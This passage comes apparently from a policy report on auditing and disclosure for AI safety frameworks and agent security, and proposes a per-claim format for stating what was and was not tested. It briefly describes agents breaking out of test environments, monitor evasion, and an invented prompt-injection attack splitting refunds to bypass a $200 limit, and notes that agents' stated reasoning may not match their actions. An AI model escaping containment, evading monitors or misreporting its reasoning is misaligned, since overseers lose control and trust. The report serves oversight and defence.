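| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission is to recommend a licensing system | No rules yet | No rules yet |

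Of the three states' measures, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, only those in Illinois require frontier developers to undergo audits. California's laws mostly regulate the auditors. A state agency will convene groups to write standards, and only auditors on the state's register may offer or conduct AI audits. The two approaches are complementary, because requiring audits achieves little if anyone can be an auditor, and a register of good auditors doesn't oblige developers to hire them. Virginia's legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

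Illinois also requires developers to write, publish and annually update a framework for catastrophic risks. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a precise framework. For example, a developer can easily break a promise to review every alert within an hour but can hardly break one to "monitor models appropriately", even though the first promise is far more useful to the public.

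OpenAI supports the Illinois law and both California measures. However, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives the company's view that Congress, not the states, should set the rules, so that requirements for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information are the same everywhere. A single federal standard would spare developers overlapping audits. But it could be weaker than the strictest state standard, and a company that expects to influence Congress has an interest in moving the decision there.

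### The case for outside audits and the main objections

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information secret. A full description of a monitoring system would help people evade it, and details of how a company trains its models are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that publishing more information won't be enough to establish trust. An auditor who reviews the confidential evidence and publishes a conclusion can give the public something to rely on without revealing the secrets. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and may notice risks that the staff overlook.

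It also warns that nobody has settled how to do this well. Researchers still find it hard to build tests that measure what they intend to, and experts disagree about which risks matter most. A completely independent auditor can still apply a poor test. For example, the gap between scores and laboratory success in the trial by Hong and colleagues would have affected an independent auditor using a biology benchmark as much as the developer.

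Desai warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Commercial certificates have the same problem. The accusation against OpenAI over Apollo's access concerns this kind of narrowing. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge and choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's. Developers will resist some of this, partly for good reasons, because an auditor with no fixed scope can be expensive and disruptive.

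The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix, because developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, as companies seeking a SOC 2 report do. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts, as evidence that auditors have their reputations at stake. But Arthur Andersen approved those accounts despite having a reputation to lose. The threat of collapse probably makes most auditors more careful, but not careful enough in the cases that matter most.

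Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that people moving between audit firms and developers wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. A non-profit body would have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as a public board oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as a levy on all large developers, with an outside body assigning the auditors. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient auditor, but someone would have to keep the outside body independent of the companies funding it.

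The cost of an audit matters much more to small companies than to the largest developers. Desai worries that expensive assessments would shut smaller firms out. Lehane would apply frontier requirements only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models, which largely answers this concern about legal requirements. Smaller firms could still face the cost if big customers demanded the same audits from every supplier. The shop's supplier, which only builds a refund agent on someone else's model, would gain little from an examination designed for the company that trained the model.

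In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the government's voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The coalition of advocates objected that the process was confidential. Confidentiality can protect the public when it covers a model's weaknesses, but the coalition was asking for the rules of the review, which are much less sensitive. If the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell how demanding a standard a model had to meet to pass.

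Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A summary can leave out a lot, especially if the developer helps write it. It would be more trustworthy if the auditor controlled the account of what it requested and what it received. OpenAI, for example, could let a reviewer publish a list of those materials without revealing how it trains its models.

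## How do frameworks report their limits today?

Most frameworks never get an outside audit, so readers depend on publishers to disclose what they haven't tested. Many publishers do, but some put a limit far from the claim it qualifies, where it doesn't help readers who rely on the claim before finding it.

### Four documents compared

Three of the documents below are papers that propose frameworks, and the fourth is a company's product documentation. They aren't a representative sample, so they can show examples of faults but not how common those faults are.

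Raftari's paper on the 2026 break-ins by AI agents proposes the Boundary Assurance Stack, five layers of controls for keeping an agent inside its test environment. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (Malatji, 2025) sets out a method for choosing the type of AI agent that suits a security task. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more freedom in stages as they prove reliable. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* shows how the company's agent security product relates to OWASP's Top 10 lists for language model applications and for agents.

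| Document | Headline claim | Evidence | Stated limit and where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raftari | Agent security needs continuous checks on the whole system, not trust in one safeguard. | Public accounts of incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The stack is "conceptual and has not yet been empirically validated" (limitations section, near the end). |
| Malatji | Matching agents to tasks can speed up responses and strengthen long-term resilience. | A table in which Malatji matched four types of agent to six security functions | The framework "lacks empirical validation" in realistic settings (limitations section, with similar statements in the introduction and conclusion). |
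| Cheng and colleagues | The framework is "a practical foundation" for deploying agents that stay aligned with human intent. | An illustrative email agent, with an activity log and an approval screen | Nobody has validated it in production or in a comparative study (last paragraph). |
| Lakera | Some part of the product helps with all 20 risks on the two lists. | Descriptions of features, with no test results | The customer has to supply other controls (a column beside each claim). |

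Lakera's limits are the easiest to find because they are in the same rows as its claims. All 20 rows leave something to the customer. For "excessive agency", which means giving an agent more power than its task requires, the customer's share includes human approval gates. If the online shop bought the product, it would learn from that row that it was still responsible for the $200 rule. Lakera also notes that some integrations are still on its roadmap. But the shop wouldn't learn how well any of the features work. Lakera says that the product screens incoming content for prompt injection, but not how many malicious emails get through.

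Raftari is the most specific about what would count against the framework. The paper sets out seven hypotheses and describes an experiment to test them. One hypothesis is that limits enforced by software will prevent more unauthorised actions than limits written into an agent's instructions. If conventional controls did equally well at lower cost, Raftari would count that against the framework's extra complexity. This makes the admission that the framework is untested much more useful, because readers know which result to look for. The evidence is still missing, just as the Cloud Security Alliance's Autonomy Levels results were still not independent after it disclosed that they came from self-assessment.

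### Recurring faults

A paper can state its limits accurately but too late for some readers to see them. Cheng and colleagues write in their conclusion that the framework supports progress towards autonomy "while maintaining operational safety and alignment". They say that nobody has validated it three paragraphs later, at the end of the paper. They do label the email agent as illustrative when they introduce it, but someone who reads only the abstract will see neither warning. Raftari's paper has the same problem to a lesser degree. It gives a formula for the risk that an agent crosses a boundary, with weights for factors such as the agent's capabilities and the quality of monitoring. Five sections later, Raftari explains that the model is a research specification, not a calibrated predictor. Anyone who copied the formula into a risk report could easily miss that the weights have no values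 yet.

The abstract of Malatji's paper lists faster response times among the benefits that "conceptual validation" demonstrates, but the limitations section lists response times during attacks among the questions that remain unanswered. For the validation, Malatji followed part of the framework's own method and drew up a table matching agents to tasks. This shows that someone can follow those steps, but it doesn't test whether the matches are good.

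Malatji leaves testing to future work, as do Cheng and colleagues. Malatji names what to measure, including response times and false alarms, whereas Cheng and colleagues only recommend evaluation across different agents and settings. Deferring a test is often reasonable. Malatji had no funding for the study, and a trial across several companies' security teams would be expensive. But Malatji already advises organisations to adopt the framework, and writes that the approach helps them to invest in AI security tools "with confidence". That claim ought to wait for the pilot studies.

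Missing information about a category is harder to spot. Lakera says an empty cell in its table means that a layer of the product is not the "primary place" where the product contributes, so the layer might contribute a little or nothing. The discovery and risk assessment column is empty for unexpected code execution, so a customer can't tell whether the product ever checks for that risk in advance.

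A high overall score can also hide threats that a framework doesn't address. OWASP's guidance on agents, which Nguyen and colleagues ranked first, averaged 1.798 out of 3 across 193 threats and got the top mark on 28. These figures are consistent with its 65.3% coverage only if coverage means the share of threats that scored at least 2 (126 of them), not a percentage of the maximum score. The other 67 threats got the lowest mark, which a buyer told only that OWASP ranked first wouldn't know.

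Some frameworks do not report their limits for AI agents because of when they were written. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) concludes that assessing an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be only partial, because both were finished before or while agents emerged. A supplier could truthfully call its refund agent "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" without mentioning that the assessment was partial.

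Calling a framework "aligned" with another can also obscure how coarse the comparison is. Malatji describes the framework as aligned with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and lists among its contributions a table linking agents to NIST's subcategories. The table has six rows, one for each of NIST's main functions, while NIST's framework has 106 subcategories.

The word "supports", which Cheng and colleagues use often, causes similar trouble. It can mean that a system has a feature or that evidence backs a claim. "The framework supports human oversight" may mean only that there is an approval button, but a hurried buyer could take it to mean that the oversight works. Publishers can also make a claim without stating it. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines one publisher's descriptions of six compressed AI models, which are versions shrunk to cost less to run. The evidence behind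 the claims was the same each time. Three descriptions made the claim in a sentence, two put two scores side by side, and one conveyed it only through a cell in a table. Someone reading the table may draw the same conclusion as someone reading the sentence, but has no wording to challenge.

Finally, some publishers state a limit and then downplay it. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), which proposes a way to govern agents, acknowledges limits in the breadth and authorship of its tests. It then advises readers to see these as defining the "current scope of empirical evidence" and not as signs of inconsistency in the model. That may be fair, but a consistent model can still fail when other people test it.

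### What the AI Agent Index found

Systematic studies can show how common such gaps are. For products, the best source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), which documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The sample includes chat assistants, browser agents and tools that businesses use to build their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources. Each person handled the same fields for every agent to keep the coding consistent. At least one other person reviewed each entry. They discussed and resolved 37 disagreements among the 1,350 entries. They gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% responded, and four of the 30 had substantive comments.

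Staufer and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of Lakera's empty cells by writing "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they had confirmed that something didn't exist. They marked 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%) "None found", including 135 of the 240 entries (56%) in the eight safety fields.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | 42 of 96 (44%) |
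| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business tools | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Yet 25 of the 30 had documentation of at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, so at least 20 agents had a documented compliance standard but no disclosed internal safety results. Buyers of these products can get evidence for a conformity claim far more easily than for an effectiveness claim.

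Published safety results often cover the model inside an agent rather than the agent itself. Only four agents had their own system cards. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. For example, the supplier of the shop's refund agent could link to the model developer's system card, which would contain nothing about the supplier's payment tool.

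The Index measures disclosure, so a company that tests thoroughly in private looks the same as one that doesn't test. The Index raises this possibility about the Chinese developers, only one of which had published a safety framework. Even if a company does test in private, a buyer can't use a test that nobody outside the company has seen. The Index's results are also nearly a year old, and some of the companies may have published more since.

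### What system cards leave out

The large AI developers publish much more, so the gaps in their reports differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It covers only question-based tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For most of the tests, two analysts separately compared the report with STREAM, a published standard for reporting such tests. All three authors then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and invited the companies to object.

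Of 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one of the three reports, another 8 were met only in part, and 7 were not met at all. None of the reports included an example question or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong. Raftari specified such a result for a framework that nobody has tried, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a company that has already run its tests.

Omissions like these can change what a result seems to mean. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, they found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. In another case, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer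 per question. When the test's designers later ran a harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but not that the easier version might not show a difference between the models.

Three reports are a small sample, and the models are now old. STREAM came out after the reports, so the companies weren't ignoring a known standard, and McCaslin was applying a standard whose development she had led. But Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available at the time, so the typical report was probably worse. Other studies found similar gaps elsewhere. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the documentation of models that anyone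 can download. The safety sections often rely on warnings that apply to every language model, such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining how anyone tested the model or when it failed.

A more complete report doesn't necessarily describe better tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for presenting test results, warns that developers may treat a high score for completeness as evidence of rigour. A company could meet every STREAM criterion with a detailed report of a poor test. The grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index also need careful interpretation, because they are averages of experts' judgements and nobody audited the companies' systems to produce them. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers.

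### Changes that developers don't announce

Readers of a safety framework also need to know whether its commitments and stated limits remain in the next version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, identified the material changes.

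Developers failed to identify 64% of the changes under a strict standard, which required their account to show that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. They failed to identify 30% under a lenient standard, which also accepted a mention of the general type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

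These numbers depend heavily on the coding, and a Claude model did the first round. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has more framework versions in the collection than any other developer. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows. Three repeat runs by the same model mostly agreed with one another, but that is a weak check because a model can repeat its own mistakes. No second person coded the data independently, and doing so for even a hundred rows would make the findings much more convincing.

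Developers can show how a framework has changed with little effort by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. Anthropic has done this since version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, marking every change to the text. California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify their frameworks, but a developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed.

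### When an unsupported claim breaks the law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires companies to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before they advertise it. A company can break this substantiation rule even if the claim later turns out to be true. If a company advertises that tests prove something, it must have tests that prove it.

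The FTC's case against Workado shows how the rule applies to AI. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, and the FTC accused the company of having no substantiation for that figure (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*). The FTC also alleged that Workado sold the tool for general use although it was trained almost entirely on academic writing (the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). The FTC put the tool's true accuracy at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch.

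Workado settled without a fine, and the FTC finalised the order in August 2025. Workado may not make claims about how well the tool works unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* lists three other duties: keeping that evidence, notifying customers and sending the FTC annual compliance reports.

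In a newer case, the FTC (2026) finalised orders in August 2026 requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of deceiving customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". The FTC called the claims in that case false. Workado's case is closer to the problem with frameworks because it concerned the gap between what the company had evidence for and what it told customers.

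Suppose the supplier of the shop's refund agent advertised that the agent "stops 98% of refund fraud" after testing it only on 50 emails that the supplier's own staff wrote. Like Workado, the supplier would be making a general claim from narrow evidence. A note about the 50 emails on page 30 of the manual probably wouldn't be enough, because the FTC expects companies to state important qualifications clearly and conspicuously. Advertising the agent as "aligned with OWASP" would be legally safer, since the phrase promises no measurable result. It would still carry some legal risk, because the FTC also considers what customers would reasonably take an advertisement to mean.

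The rule covers selling, so it would rarely apply to a researcher who proposes a free framework in a paper. Malatji declares no financial interest in the work, so the rule probably doesn't apply to the phrase "conceptual validation". But a company that used the phrase "validated framework" to advertise its own security agents would need evidence for whatever its customers took "validated" to mean.

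## How should a framework state what it has not tested?

A framework publisher can avoid most of these faults by stating, next to each claim, how it tested the claim and what it did not test. Auditors, safety engineers and AI evaluators already have conventions for this that the publisher can borrow.

### How auditors limit their conclusions

Accountants check many statements besides company accounts, such as companies' sustainability reports. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for this work and defines two levels of assurance.

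Suppose the online shop states that staff approved every refund above $200 last quarter. For reasonable assurance, an assessor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low. The assessor might test the approval setting and check fifty refunds, then give an opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, perhaps interviewing a manager and looking at ten refunds, and accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The assessor then reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

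A hurried reader can mistake "we found no problems" for "there are no problems". Limited assurance also ranges from barely useful to almost as strong as reasonable assurance, so a reader learns little from the label alone. The IAASB therefore expects the report to summarise what the assessor did. "We reviewed past incidents" could describe an afternoon's work or a year's, so a framework publisher should also summarise what it did.

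The standard also allows separate conclusions on different parts of a statement, at different levels of assurance. A publisher could likewise report strong evidence that large refunds wait in the queue and weak evidence that staff reject the fake ones, instead of using one word such as "validated" for both.

When an assessor can't fully support a statement, the conclusion depends on whether evidence is missing or the statement is wrong, and on how much of the statement is affected. If the shop had lost its records for August, the assessor might give a qualified conclusion that staff approved every large refund "except for" any in August, which nobody could check. If the shop had lost all its records, the assessor would decline to give a conclusion, which auditors call a disclaimer. If the records were complete but showed that staff never approved refunds in euros, the assessor could again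 give a qualified conclusion. If staff had failed to approve most large refunds, the assessor would give an adverse conclusion, that the shop's statement is wrong.

Two auditing habits would improve most frameworks. Auditors state any exception in the conclusion itself, so readers see the two together. They also distinguish missing evidence from bad results, which a framework's limitations section often mixes together.

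### How safety engineers record doubts

A defeater is a reason to doubt the argument in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. One defeater is that the drone might meet unexpected turbulence higher up. Engineers could test the drone in turbulence, limit its altitude, or accept the doubt and write it down.

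Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for recording a doubt. A framework publisher could use many of them unchanged, such as recording who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it concerns, where it applies, what risk remains after any fix, and what should prompt a new review. They also recommend keeping the doubts that reviewers rejected, with the reasons, so that the next reviewer can check the reasoning. They tried their cards for recording doubts on two case studies but have not yet tested whether the cards help other people find faults.

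Engineers have tried to express the remaining doubt as a number. One convention counts how many doubts they have resolved, such as 9 of 12. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the convention doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each resolved doubt. A publisher could also inflate the count by adding 20 trivial doubts and resolving them all, which would turn 9 of 12 into 29 of 32 while the three serious doubts remained open.

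Assigning a probability to each step of an argument can show how a series of fairly convincing steps leads to an unconvincing conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for hacking. That part has seven components, all of which must hold, so 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). Conversely, a publisher who is 95% sure of each of seven steps should be only about 70% sure of the conclusion (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and its designers no longer recommend it for general use because it ignores how the parts of an argument support one another.

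Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that confidence can't be reduced to a single measurement, and assess the remaining doubts separately from the case in favour. A framework should do the same. Naming the one serious unresolved doubt would help the shop much more than giving an overall score of 87%.

### How AI evaluators report tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the STREAM standard, whose 28 criteria Reed and colleagues used to assess system cards. A report must identify the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. It must also state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. In one of the paper's examples, a score below 60% is strong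 evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, but a higher score only means that more testing is needed.

Two further rules are useful for frameworks. The report should describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and the information has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a limitation explained only in another document.

A newer standard, *Evaluation Cards*, traces each score back to exactly what the evaluators measured. For example, it traces "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on one part of one version of that mathematics benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* applies the standard to about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the reports left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. Readers of a framework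 should therefore expect most results to come from a single assessor, and they need to know who that was.

These standards concern tests of models, whereas the shop uses a whole system. AIUC's July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board is closer to the shop's problem. It recommends that banks and other financial institutions write an assurance conclusion for each AI system whose use is important or risky enough. The conclusion should identify:

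- the system assessed and its "operating envelope", meaning the tasks, tools, limits and approval rules within which it may run
- the evidence and tests considered
- the main findings and limitations
- the remaining risks and any conditions of approval
- the person accountable for the decision
- the events or changes that will require a new assessment.

The list is sensible despite AIUC's commercial interest, and following it doesn't require buying AIUC's certificate. A framework publisher can adopt every item except naming the accountable person. The shop would have to add that name itself, because it decides whether to run a refund agent.

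AIUC also recommends relying on records of an agent's actions, such as its payments, rather than on the agent's explanation of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. The evidence for an attack test on the refund agent should therefore be the payment log.

### A format for each claim

Combining these conventions gives a format with ten fields, which a publisher would complete separately for each claim.

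| Field | What the publisher writes | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | One claim, fixed before the test, including what would count as a pass | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Evidence type | Incident mapping, standards alignment, attack tests, a certificate or production data | AIUC |
| Version | The version of the framework and of any system tested, with its settings | McCaslin and colleagues |
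| Conditions | What the assessor did, and on how many cases | IAASB |
| Result and uncertainty | The counts, the margin of error (or why there isn't one) and a status label | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Assessor and interests | Who did the work, who paid, and what they gain from a good result | AIUC |
| Date | When the assessor finished | AIUC |
| Exclusions | What a reader might wrongly assume the test covered | IAASB |
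| Known failures | What went wrong, including faults fixed since | Gohar and colleagues |
| Retest when | The changes or events after which nobody should rely on the result | Gohar and colleagues |

The last field serves the same purpose as the automatic expiry that Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings.

W3C, the consortium that maintains web standards, has a vocabulary for reporting test results with five outcomes: passed, failed, cannot tell, inapplicable and untested. The status labels below follow it closely. The examples concern the shop's refund agent, and all the figures are invented.

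| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and passed | The result met the mark set beforehand. | "The agent pays no single refund above $200 without staff approval." It paid none in 400 attacks. |
| Tested and failed | The result missed the mark. | "No email can get more than $200 from the agent without staff approval." In 14 of the 400 attacks, the agent paid several smaller refunds that came to more. |
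| Tested without a clear result | The evidence fits both a pass and a fail. | "Lowering the limit to $100 does not make more honest customers give up." Fourteen gave up with the lower limit and nine with the usual one. |
| Not tested | Someone could test the claim, but nobody has. | "Adopting the framework reduces a shop's refund losses." |
| Not applicable | The claim can't apply to this system. | "The agent ignores malicious instructions in phone calls." It handles only email. |

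Publishers may be tempted to present an unclear result as good news. If the shop had assigned equal numbers of customers to the two limits, 14 giving up under the lower limit and 9 under the higher one would be consistent with the lower limit causing anything from a third fewer customers to give up to more than three times as many. "We found no significant effect" would be true, but it could lead the shop to think the lower limit was harmless.

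A publisher can also easily misuse "not applicable" by applying it to a test that would be awkward to run, so the label should always come with a reason that an outsider can check. If the supplier later lets the agent take phone calls, the label for that claim has to change to "not tested" until someone tests it.

A publisher should never leave the status blank. If it doesn't know whether anyone has run a test, it can write "not tested" and correct the entry if it learns of one.

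### The refund agent's entries

Suppose the publisher of the shop's framework fills in the format for four claims, using the refund agent as its test system. These figures are also invented.

| Field | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence type | Incident mapping | Standards alignment | Attack tests | Production data |
| Exact wording | "The framework has a category for at least 90% of the refund-agent incidents we collect from the first half of 2026." | "At least 10 of the framework's 12 controls overlap with an outcome in NIST's AI RMF 1.0." | "In our tests, the agent pays no single refund above $200 without staff approval." | "At one shop, a $100 approval limit leads to fewer improper refunds than a $200 limit." |
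| Version | Framework 2.1, frozen on 15 December 2025 | Framework 2.1 | Framework 2.1; agent 4.2 with a $200 limit | Framework 2.1; agent 4.2 with the shop's usual staff |
| Conditions | Two people separately coded 40 public incidents that began after the freeze. | Two people separately compared the controls with NIST's text. | Testers sent 400 emails to a full copy of the shop's system and revised them after each failure. | The shop randomly assigned 10,000 requests to one of the limits from March to May, then counted fraud found within 90 days. |
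| Result and uncertainty | 37 of 40 fitted (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.74. No margin of error, because the incidents are not a random sample. | 10 of 12 overlapped: 3 were narrower than NIST's outcome, 7 partly overlapped and none were equal. The mappers disagreed on one. | 0 of 400. No upper limit, because the attempts were not independent. | 25 of 5,000 with the $100 limit and 50 of 5,000 with the $200 limit: 50% fewer (95% interval: 19% to 69%). |
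| Status | Tested and passed | Tested and passed | Tested and passed | Tested and passed |
| Assessor and interests | Two employees of the publisher, which sells training in the framework | The same two employees | An outside firm that the publisher paid | The shop's fraud team, which had proposed the lower limit |
| Date | 10 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 4 September 2026 |
| Exclusions | Unreported incidents, attacks that failed, and whether any control would have prevented harm | Whether the controls work, and whether NIST agrees with the mapping | Emails with photographs, stolen staff passwords, and whether staff would reject a fake request | Other shops, and whether either limit is better than having no approval rule |
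| Known failures | Three incidents in which an agent paid twice after a timeout fitted no category. | Two controls, on refund speed and customer notices, have no counterpart. | In 14 attacks, the agent paid several smaller refunds that came to more than $200. | 65 honest refunds took more than two days, compared with 20 under the $200 limit. |
| Retest when | The categories change, or a new incident fits none of them. | NIST revises the AI RMF, or the controls change. | The model, instructions, tools or limit change, or someone reports a new kind of attack. | The limits, staffing or payment provider change. |

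All four claims passed, but none of them shows that adopting the framework reduces losses. The production trial comes closest, but it compared two settings of one rule at one shop. The publisher should therefore list loss reduction, the claim that would matter most to a buyer, as "not tested" beside the four passes.

Claim 3 also shows why a claim's exact wording must be fixed before testing. If the publisher had written the claim after seeing the results, it could have chosen words that avoided the 14 successful attacks. In this example it fixed two claims beforehand, and the broader one, that no email can get more than $200 out of the agent without approval, failed. That failure needs its own entry, because a shop that saw it only in the "known failures" field of a claim that passed might not realise how serious it was.

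### Rewriting an overclaim

With this evidence, the publisher might be tempted to put "Validated against real incidents and aligned with NIST" on its home page. Each half has some support, but a reader could easily conclude that the framework prevents incidents and that NIST approves of it. The publisher has no evidence for either conclusion. A version that states only what it showed would be:

"We sorted 40 published refund-agent incidents from early 2026 into the framework's categories, and 37 fitted. Ten of the framework's 12 controls overlap with outcomes in NIST's AI RMF 1.0, by our own mapping, which NIST has not reviewed. We have not tested whether following the framework prevents incidents or reduces losses."

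The rewrite replaces "validated" with what the publisher did, and "aligned" with the number of controls that overlap. It also identifies who did the mapping. It is about 50 words long, so it still fits on a home page. If there is room for only one line, the publisher could write "Has categories for 37 of 40 incidents we collected; effect on losses not tested". The publisher should keep the second half, because without it the line would imply more than the publisher knows.

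The same method works for weaker evidence. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance could say of its Autonomy Levels framework: "We used the framework to describe ten incidents, some of which began before we published it. We did the assessment ourselves and have not tested whether the framework prevents harm."

### Objections to disclosure

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it helps attackers. A fraudster who reads that the refund agent paid several smaller refunds can copy the method, and even a list of untested features can help an attacker decide where to look. Publishers can reduce this risk by describing a failure without explaining how to reproduce it. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that disclosure lets others judge an evaluation's quality and limits, but the institute doesn't want evaluators to publish everything.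 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its approach as "selective disclosure", stating the purpose and method of a test while withholding sensitive data and details of successful attacks. To guard against abuse, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer that withholds details can give them to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them.

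For the refund agent, the publisher could state in the public entry that 14 attacks got round the $200 limit, and send the emails privately to shops that use the framework. Withholding the emails would hide a complicated attack better than a simple one. Anyone who knows that 14 attacks got round a $200 limit can probably guess how, so the publisher would do better to add a daily limit for each customer before publishing the failure. Independent confirmation is also harder to arrange for a small product, since a government institute that tests frontier models is unlikely to examine a refund agent. Without it, the publisher alone decides what is too sensitive to publish, and may withhold a result because it is embarrassing.

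Publishers may also fear that disclosing failures will put customers off. A supplier that lists a failed test could lose a sale to a rival that lists nothing, even if the rival's agent is worse. In theory, sceptical buyers can give suppliers a reason to publish. Suppose three suppliers' agents fail 2%, 6% and 10% of attack tests, and buyers assume that a silent supplier's agent is average, at 6%. The best supplier gains by publishing its 2%. Buyers then assume 8% for the two that remain silent, so the supplier with 6% gains by publishing too. Only the supplier with 10% stays silent, and buyers can infer that its agent is the worst.

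Real markets don't seem to work this way yet. The AI Agent Index found no public information for more than half of its safety entries, so suppliers apparently lose little by staying silent. The argument also depends on buyers knowing that every supplier has run the test. A supplier that suspects a bad result can avoid testing and truthfully write "not tested". Large buyers could reduce both problems by requiring every bidder to complete the same entries and test the few claims that matter most to the buyer. A single shop has much less power to insist. Laws against unsupported advertising claims help a little by making overclaiming riskier, but they don't make a candid supplier more attractive than a silent one. Until more buyers ask for this information, some suppliers that publish it honestly will probably lose business.

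Long lists of limits can also turn into boilerplate. Lawyers could attach the same 60 exclusions to every claim, and readers would skip them. In safety engineering, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) warns that excessive caution leads to verbose safety cases, with unnecessary evidence included "just in case". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent empty answers by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they would ask whether a report states the experience of the people who wrote the test questions, rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test.

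Similarly, a publisher can cut any exclusion that would be equally true of any other agent, such as "AI systems may make mistakes." "We did not test emails with photographs" is worth keeping because it is specific to this test and the shop can use it to decide what to test next. Tying each exclusion to one claim also keeps the lists short. But somebody must still judge which exclusions readers need, and a publisher allowed to list only a few has an excuse to leave out the worst ones. An outside reviewer could catch those omissions, at extra cost.

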